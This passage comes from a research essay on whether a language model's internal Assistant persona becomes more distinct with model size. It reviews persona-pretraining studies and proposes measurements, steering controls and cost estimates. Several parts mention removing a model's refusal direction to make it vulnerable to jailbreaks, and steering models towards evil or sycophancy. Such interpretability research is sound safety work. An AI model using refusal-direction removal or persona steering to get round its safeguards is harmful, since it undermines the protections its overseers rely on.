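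The early checkpoints are indirect evidence about small models. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens has used about as much computation as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 84 billion, which is very little by current standards. If a model trained this lightly already has a working direction for evil, a fully trained small model probably has one too, although equal computation doesn't guarantee equal ability. It would be surprising if small chat models lacked such directions altogether, but how distinct the directions are remains an open question.

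### Writing the Assistant into pre-training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted the persona they wanted into the pre-training text from the start, rather than leaving the Assistant to emerge from whatever characters the text contains.

They first wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the persona. A language model then wrote first-person reflections on about 10% of the pre-training documents (half harmful and half harmless by volume), judging the preceding text against the constitution. A special marker before each reflection signalled the change of speaker. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

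Minder and colleagues trained several versions of each model. They included the reflections throughout pre-training for one version, included the same reflections only near the end for another, and left them out for a third. All the versions then received the same post-training, with answers written in the persona's style.

The experiment used two models, one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. The table shows how much better the models did when the reflections appeared throughout pre-training instead of only near the end.

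| Improvement, percentage points | 1.7B, 100B tokens | 3B, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Accuracy on hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

On the dilemmas, the advantage over models that never saw the reflections grew from about 2 points to 18. But it stayed about the same on the full set of constitution questions, and adding reflections only near the end was enough to make models resist jailbreaks.

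In these results, training data increased along with model size, so size alone may not explain why the larger models learned a persona better. The number of parameters rose by a factor of only 1.8, while the number of tokens rose by a factor of 5. Together these increased computation 8.8-fold, and on a logarithmic scale about three quarters of that increase came from the extra tokens. Minder and colleagues describe the benefit as growing with the pre-training budget, which is more accurate than saying that it grows with size.

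A persona learned in pre-training also doesn't automatically become the Assistant. Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used the original answers from the source datasets instead of answers in the same style as the reflections. Minder and colleagues call the link between the two stages *persona binding*. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model that had seen reflections throughout pre-training still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model without reflections never cited them. Pre-training can supply part of the Assistant's character, but post-training affects how much of it appears.

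Stronger training also had a drawback. When Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the models' activations, all the models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained on reflections lost the most resistance. This may be because better-aligned models represent harmful behaviour more sharply, which makes the representation easier to find and remove. Schreiber and Goldstein suggested something similar about emergent misalignment. If this is right, training can sharpen a safety-related direction without an increase in model size, but neither group measured how sharp the directions were.

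Minder and colleagues' main results also concern behaviour, not the assistant direction. Researchers interested in how this pre-training changes a model's activations commented on an earlier forum post, also titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, about the smaller model. The team replied that measuring the effect reliably was one of its main priorities.

### Why released models confound size with training

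Minder and colleagues knew exactly how the training of their two models differed. Outsiders often don't know this about released models, and at least three differences between those models can look like an effect of size.

A developer may train its largest model on more text, or spend more on its post-training because customers will use it for the hardest tasks. Suppose that d′ rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in training tokens and doesn't depend on parameter count. If the developer trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion, the larger model will have a d′ 0.5 higher, and a plot of d′ against size will show a real increase that comes entirely from the extra tokens.

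Differences in post-training could also hide or reverse an effect of size. In OLMo-3, steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly during DPO. If a larger model received more of this kind of training, steering it away from the Assistant might be harder for that reason alone.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. A distilled model isn't an independent example of what a model of its size can do, because some of what it learned came from the larger model. The compressed Ministral 3 3B model mentioned earlier is a related case.

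Distillation could bias the comparison in either direction. A small model distilled from a larger one might copy a clear, consistent Assistant that it would not have developed with ordinary training, which would make separation look independent of size. Or it might learn to imitate the larger model's answers without developing the same distinctions between characters. A series with both distilled and ordinary models could therefore show a jump where the training method changes, which a researcher might mistake for a threshold in size.

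**AI assistants in pre-training text.** The data used to train new models now includes text about earlier chatbots and conversations with them. Marks and colleagues think this may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that later models can draw on. So a newer model may have a clearer concept of the Assistant before post-training than an older model of the same size.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides experimental evidence that such text matters. It compares 6.9-billion-parameter models that were trained from scratch and differed only in what their pre-training text contained about AI systems. Adding more positive discussion of AI made the models better aligned when the prompt described them as an AI assistant, and the improvement lasted through post-training. This shows an effect on the Assistant's behaviour at a fixed size, but not necessarily on how distinct the Assistant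 is from other characters.

This confound is most serious when researchers compare models from different years. In a size series trained on the same text, the material about chatbots is the same for every model. But a base model trained on that material is no longer a clean example of a model without the Assistant. The small set of vectors that turned Qwen3-4B-Base into an assistant may have worked partly because the model's pre-training text already included examples of how assistants talk.

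The three differences can also offset one another. If a large model received more post-training while a smaller model in the same family benefited from distillation, released models might show no trend even if size had an effect.

### How size could still matter

Even if data and training create the assistant direction, size may limit how finely a model can represent the characters in its data. To explain odd mistakes, such as a chat model claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that a model can represent the Assistant as knowledgeable and still portray it badly, just as an author can't write a character who knows more chemistry than the author does. A model with limited abilities might similarly fail to represent what distinguishes the Assistant from a patient human consultant, however many examples it saw.

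Some of the training results fit this view. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in Minder and colleagues' study had much the same priorities whether or not they had seen the reflections, and ranked learning and creativity highest. At 3 billion parameters, the models that had seen reflections throughout pre-training put truthfulness and justice first. The extra tokens may explain why this kind of data had an effect only at the larger scale, but we would also expect that if small models can follow the wording of a persona's principles more easily than they can infer its broader values.

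Minder and colleagues also found that versions of the larger model trained on reflections near the end of pre-training lost a little general ability. They suggest that this may be chance, or that the persona took up capacity that would otherwise have stored facts. If capacity were the limit, one might expect the smaller model to lose more, yet it showed no such loss. However, the larger model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, compared with 59 for the smaller one, so it may have had less capacity to spare.

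A larger model might represent the other characters in more detail as well as the Assistant, so the Assistant wouldn't necessarily stand out more. Size should help most to distinguish the Assistant from characters that differ from it subtly, such as a careful human expert who gives the same advice.

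## How to test the claim across model sizes

A research group with a few GPUs could test the claim directly by applying the method of Lu and colleagues to two series of released chat models. The group could add a baseline to show whether a change with size is specific to the Assistant or common to all characters.

### Choosing the models

The test needs two series of dense models from different developers, each with at least five sizes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is probably the best choice for one of them, although newer models have overtaken it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pre-training corpus of 18 trillion tokens and seven dense sizes, each with a base and a chat version.

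| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| 14B | 48 | 5,120 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| 72B | 80 | 8,192 |

The layer counts come from the Qwen Team. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the widths of the models up to 7B, *Reviser* (2026) gives the width of the 32B model, and Guda's study covers the 14B and 72B models.

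The 14B and 32B models have the same width, so a rise in d′ between them can't come from extra coordinates. It could come from more parameters in each layer as well as from more layers, since the parameter count more than doubles while the number of layers rises by only a third. The 1.5B and 7B models allow the opposite comparison, because both have 28 layers but the 7B model is 2.3 times as wide.

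The Qwen Team used its earlier 72-billion-parameter models to write some of the pre-training text. This is a mild form of distillation, but it affects the whole series, so it shouldn't favour the small models. The small models may not have seen all 18 trillion tokens, so researchers should check this before attributing a difference to size.

Google's Gemma 3 could be the second series, with five sizes from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters. Its main drawback is that Google probably trained it by distillation. Hu and colleagues note that Google distilled the 2B and 9B models of the previous generation, Gemma 2, from a larger teacher, and trained the 9B model on four times as much text as the 2B. A trend across the Gemma 3 series would still be evidence about the effect of size if Google treated every size the same way, but a jump between two sizes could reflect a change of teacher.

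Other series are less suitable:

| Series | Dense sizes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | Alibaba probably distilled the small models |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | Same developer as Qwen2.5, and a different kind of layer |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | Sizes from more than one release, and the largest is costly to run |
| Gemma 4 | 12B, 31B | Too few ordinary dense models |
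| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | Too few sizes |

The Qwen3 sizes and the four smaller Llama sizes come from *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), and the OLMo sizes come from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* mentions the 405B Llama model. Gemma 4 launched with a dense 31B model, a mixture-of-experts model and two "effective" sizes for phones, according to HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*. *J-tau* (2026) also lists a 12B version.

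Filling gaps in a series of model sizes with models from another generation would be a mistake. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports Alibaba's claim that this 27-billion-parameter model outperforms a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. A plot that mixed the two generations could make differences between them look like effects of size.

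Researchers should also include some models with the same shape but different training, to see how much difference training alone can make. IBM's Granite 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 each include an 8B model with 40 layers and a width of 4,096. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same number of layers, number of attention heads and inner layer size for the 32B models of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

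### Writing responses and reading identical ones

Every model gets the same 100 of Lu and colleagues' 275 roles, with two system prompts per role, and the same 60 questions, which makes 12,000 in-character responses per model. The default Assistant answers each question twice, once without a system prompt and once with a neutral one, so it has 120 responses, as many as each role. The 100 roles should include many that resemble the Assistant, because a role as different as a ghost is probably easy to separate from it even in small models.

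In the writing condition, each model generates its own responses, and the same judge decides which are in character. This is the usual method, but it doesn't separate how well a model represents a character from how well it plays one.

In the reading condition, every model in a series processes the same transcripts and generates nothing. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they ran a chat model's responses through its base model. Researchers should first remove the system prompts, leaving only the question and the response. Any separation must then come from the text itself rather than the role-play instruction, which the default Assistant never receives.

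The Assistant in the transcripts may not match the Assistant of the model being tested. It would be best to use two sets of transcripts written by models from the same series, one by the largest chat model and one by a mid-sized one. A model may separate its own writing unusually well, so a trend that appears in only one set would be suspect.

If separation rises with size in the writing condition but not the reading condition, larger models play characters more distinctly without representing the same text any better. A rise in both would be stronger evidence that the representation itself improves. Base models can also do the reading task, since it doesn't require following instructions. If the trend appears only in chat models, as it did for evaluation awareness in Gemma 3, post-training must be part of the explanation.

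### Building and scoring the direction

For each model and condition, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the activations over each response's tokens, at the layer halfway through the network.
2. Split the roles and the questions at random into two halves, one for building the direction and one for scoring it.
3. In the building half, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation within personas. Then subtract the mean of the role vectors from the Assistant's mean to get the direction.
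4. Apply the same scaling to the scoring half and project its responses onto the direction. Compute d′ and AUROC for the Assistant against the roles.
5. Swap the halves, repeat the whole procedure with 20 random splits, and average the results.

Both the roles and the questions are new at step 4, so a direction that mainly detects theatrical language should do badly there.

The halfway point is layer 12 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and layer 40 in the largest. Choosing the depth in advance matters because the best layer can move a long way with model size, as Manek found for evaluation awareness. Hu and colleagues reported results at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth, and the same three depths would work here. The 50% depth should decide the result, and the other two would show whether the result depends on the choice of depth.

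Statement (b), that the Assistant contrast takes a larger share of the variation between personas, needs an extra correction because the share expected by chance depends on the model. Hu and colleagues corrected their similarity scores for chance by comparing them with 200 random permutations. A version for this experiment would replace the Assistant's responses with a random mix of in-character ones, recompute the share 200 times and take a high percentile of the results as the threshold:

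calibrated share = (observed share − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

If the observed share is below the threshold, the calibrated share is 0. Suppose a small model has an observed share of 30% and a threshold of 10%, and a large model has an observed share of 28% and a threshold of 4%. Their calibrated shares are 22% and 25%, so the calibrated share rises slightly with model size even though the observed share falls.

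### Comparing the Assistant with every other persona

The most important control is to repeat the calculation for every role. For the pirate, this means subtracting the mean of the other roles from the pirate's mean, then testing the resulting direction on new roles and questions. The comparison excludes the Assistant, and each role contributes as many responses as the Assistant does. This gives 100 values of d′, which show how distinct an ordinary character is in that model.

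The Assistant's lead is its distance above the average role, in standard deviations:

lead = (Assistant's d′ − mean of the roles' d′) / standard deviation of the roles' d′

Here is an example with five roles and invented numbers:

| d′ against the other personas | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Pirate | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Ghost | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Hermit | 1.4 | 2.5 |
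| Tutor | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Consultant | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the five roles | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation of the five roles | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Assistant's lead | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The Assistant's d′ rises by half, which would take its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98. But the average role gains more, so the Assistant's lead shrinks, and the Assistant drops from second place to third. A study that measured only the Assistant would miss this and report that it becomes much more distinct with size. For these two models, statement (a), that the groups separate better, is true, but statement (d), that the Assistant stands out more than other personas do, is false. If the Assistant's d′ in the large model had been 3.7, its lead would have been 1.5 and (d) would also have been true.

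Researchers should report the Assistant's rank and the plain difference in d′ alongside the lead, because any one of them can be misleading on its own. If the Assistant comes first at every size, its rank can't show whether it becomes more distinct. The lead can shrink just because the roles' d′ values spread out, even if the Assistant's d′ rises as much as the average role's.

A harder version of the test would compare the Assistant only with the ten roles most like it. Lu and colleagues found that the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer were commonly among the closest, so researchers could use those results to choose the ten roles before measuring anything. They would also compare each control role with its own ten closest roles, such as the pirate with the smuggler. If size mainly helps with subtle distinctions, this test could show a trend even when scores on the ordinary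 one are already near the maximum.

The writing condition also needs a version of the Assistant that follows an instruction, as the other personas do. Researchers could use a system prompt to tell the model to be a helpful AI assistant, and treat the result as one more role. If the default Assistant's lead grows with size but this version's doesn't, the growth probably comes from the default Assistant having no instruction.

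### Steering at matched strength

Statement (c), that steering controls behaviour more cleanly in larger models, needs a separate experiment. Researchers should scale the steering vector to each model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did, and steer the same fraction of layers at every size. For example, one eighth of the layers would be 3 of 24 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 10 of 80 in the largest.

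Even then, the same relative push may change one model's persona more than another's. To compare side effects fairly, researchers could strengthen the push in each model until half of its answers to questions like "Who are you?" no longer come from the Assistant. They would then measure how much accuracy each model loses on mathematics and general knowledge at that strength. If (c) is true, larger models should lose a smaller share of their accuracy. The judge needs a separate category for incoherent answers, or a small model that starts producing nonsense will appear to have left the Assistant persona.

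Steering experiments need two comparisons. Steering along ten of the role directions would show whether control improves for the Assistant in particular, and steering along ten random directions would show what any push of that size does. *Many Are My Names* measures each effect relative to the spread of effects from random directions, so researchers can compare effects between models. It also warns that steering can move activations along the axis simply because the steering direction overlaps with it, so the test should rely on what the model writes rather than on its projections.

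### The regression and what each answer predicts

With a value for the lead at every size, researchers can fit a line for each family f:

lead = a_f + b_f × log₁₀(parameters) + error

The slope b_f is the change in the lead for a tenfold increase in size. Each family needs its own intercept and slope. Otherwise, a single line through all the models could slope upwards just because one developer's models are both larger and have a more distinct Assistant than other developers' models.

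The main limit on precision is the number of models, so collecting more responses from the same models wouldn't help much. If differences in training scatter the models around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would be about ±0.4 per tenfold increase in size for the seven Qwen2.5 models and ±0.6 for the five Gemma 3 models. Qwen2.5 covers a little over two tenfold increases, so even a total rise of 0.9 in the lead from its smallest model to its largest might not be statistically significant.

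MMLU scores predicted Hu and colleagues' results better than size did, so the line would be worth fitting with MMLU score instead of parameter count. But this can't show which of the two matters within Qwen2.5, because the MMLU score rises with each increase in size from 0.5B (47.5%) to 32B (83.3%). Only comparisons between model families can help separate the two.

If the Assistant becomes more diffuse with size, larger models should spread its character over more directions. To test this, researchers can train a probe to separate the groups, remove its direction from the activations and train another on what remains. They repeat this until a new probe can no longer separate the groups on held-out responses. They should do the same for the roles, because a wider model may need more rounds for any persona.

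The three possible answers make different predictions:

| Answer | Assistant's lead as size increases | Rounds of removal, relative to the roles | Models of the same shape with different training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper | Rises in both series, for reading and writing | Stay the same or fall | Differ less than small and large siblings |
| More diffuse | Stays flat or falls | Rise | Differ less than small and large siblings |
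| Training matters more | Has no consistent trend across series | Have no consistent trend | Differ more than small and large siblings |

In a fourth outcome, which also seems quite likely, d′ rises by similar amounts for the Assistant and for the roles. The claim would then be true of characters in general rather than specific to the Assistant. Researchers should write down which answer each outcome would support before they look at the results, because with this many measures, one could show a trend by chance.

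### Small, sparse and closed models

Small models may fail to hold a role. There is little direct evidence about this, but Manek's results suggest that it depends on model family as well as size. When asked to classify prompts, Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer only 60% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 97.5%, while every Qwen 2.5 model, including the 0.5B, always gave one. But classifying a prompt is much easier than staying in character as a hermit. Qwen2.5's post-training included hundreds of different system prompts, which may help its small models respond to role instructions.

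Researchers should report how many responses the judge accepts at each size, then analyse the writing condition in two ways. One analysis would use only the roles that every model in the series can play, with the same number of accepted responses from each model. This is fair but favours easy roles. The other would keep all the responses, including the failures. If the two analyses show different trends, the reading condition is the better guide. Researchers should also set a cut-off in advance for excluding models that are too weak for the writing condition. For example, they could leave out a model if fewer than 80 of the 100 roles have at least 30 accepted responses.

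Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, the total and the number used for each token, so they don't belong in the main regression. They are still worth measuring because the largest open models use this design. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion for each token, could be compared with the dense Qwen3 models. If its results resemble those of the 4B model, the number used per token probably matters more than the total. If they resemble those of the 32B model, the total probably matters more. Its width of 2,048 matches that of the dense 1.7B model, so a low d′ might be due more to width than to either count.

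Outside researchers can't include closed models such as Claude because the experiment needs access to activations, and they don't know the models' sizes. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters, but a lower bound is not enough to place a model on a size axis. The developers could run the test and publish the Assistant's lead for each model in order of size, without revealing the parameter counts.

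### What it would cost

Lu and colleagues generated 330,000 in-character responses per model. Doing the same for the twelve models in the two series would take about 4 million responses. The smaller design needs 12,120 per model, or about 145,000 in total, less than half of what Lu and colleagues generated for a single model.

Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. If responses average 300 tokens and a GPU sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the full-scale version would take about 96 GPU-hours for all twelve models, and the smaller version about 3.5. Generation is often less efficient, so the real figures could be several times higher. The 72B model needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs, because its parameters alone take about 144 gigabytes at two bytes each.

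Storage is a bigger reason to reduce the number of responses. Saving the average activation at each layer of the 72B model takes about 1.3 megabytes per response, or around 430 gigabytes in total at the original scale and 16 gigabytes in the smaller design.

Steering would require more responses than the measurements. Testing 21 directions (the Assistant, ten roles and ten random ones) at four strengths, with 200 responses for each combination, would add 16,800 responses per model. The total would still be less than a tenth of the original 330,000, not counting the benchmarks.

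A pilot could be much smaller. *Many Are My Names* built its axis from 40 neutral prompts, which the model answered once as the Assistant and once as one of four personas. Running these 80 responses on every model would take little time and would show whether the contrast is too easy even for the smallest models, in which case the full study would need harder roles.

### Training a series for the purpose

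A stronger test would be to train a series of models from scratch, with the same text in the same order and the same post-training at every size. This would rule out undisclosed differences in training.

The cheapest way to approximate this is to start from Pythia, a series of base models that the research group EleutherAI built for studies of scale. Hu and colleagues used six of them, with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. The dataset was compiled in 2020, so it contains almost nothing about modern chatbots. Researchers would only have to give each model the same post-training. However, the models are weak by current standards, and the small ones were trained on far more text relative to their size, with 750 tokens per parameter for the 0.4B model and 25 for the 12B model.

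Training a new series of models would cost more, but a research group could reuse much of an existing recipe. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists seven configurations in the style of OLMo 3, from 85 million to 3.4 billion parameters, with 8 to 32 layers and widths of 512 to 2,560. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the OLMo family as completely open source, meaning that its developers share the training data and code.

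Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training all seven models on 500 billion tokens each would take about 2.2 × 10²² operations, or roughly 16,000 GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A cluster of 64 GPUs could finish in about ten days. The largest model would have only 3.4 billion parameters, so finding no trend wouldn't rule out one in larger models.

Width and depth increase together in these configurations. Four extra models, combining 16 or 32 layers with a width of 1,024 or 2,048, would separate their effects. Saving each model at several points in training would also show whether size makes the assistant direction more distinct only after the model has trained on enough text.

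The Qwen Team found that the best learning rate and batch size depend on both model size and the amount of data, so training every size with identical settings would handicap some of them. The best compromise seems to be to keep the examples and their order the same but tune the learning rate for each size. The researchers should also repeat the post-training with at least three random seeds per size, to measure how much the lead varies for reasons other than size. The regression on released models can only estimate that variation from the scatter around the line.

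With a purpose-trained series, the researchers could also change the default character. They could post-train a second copy of each model on the same questions, with every answer in the voice of a ship's captain. The captain would then appear without a system prompt, and the helpful assistant would be one of the roles. If the captain's lead rises with size in these copies as much as the Assistant's does in the originals, the default character becomes more distinct in larger models, whichever character it is. If only the Assistant's lead rises, the cause is something about the Assistant itself, such as how the pre-training text portrays helpful experts.
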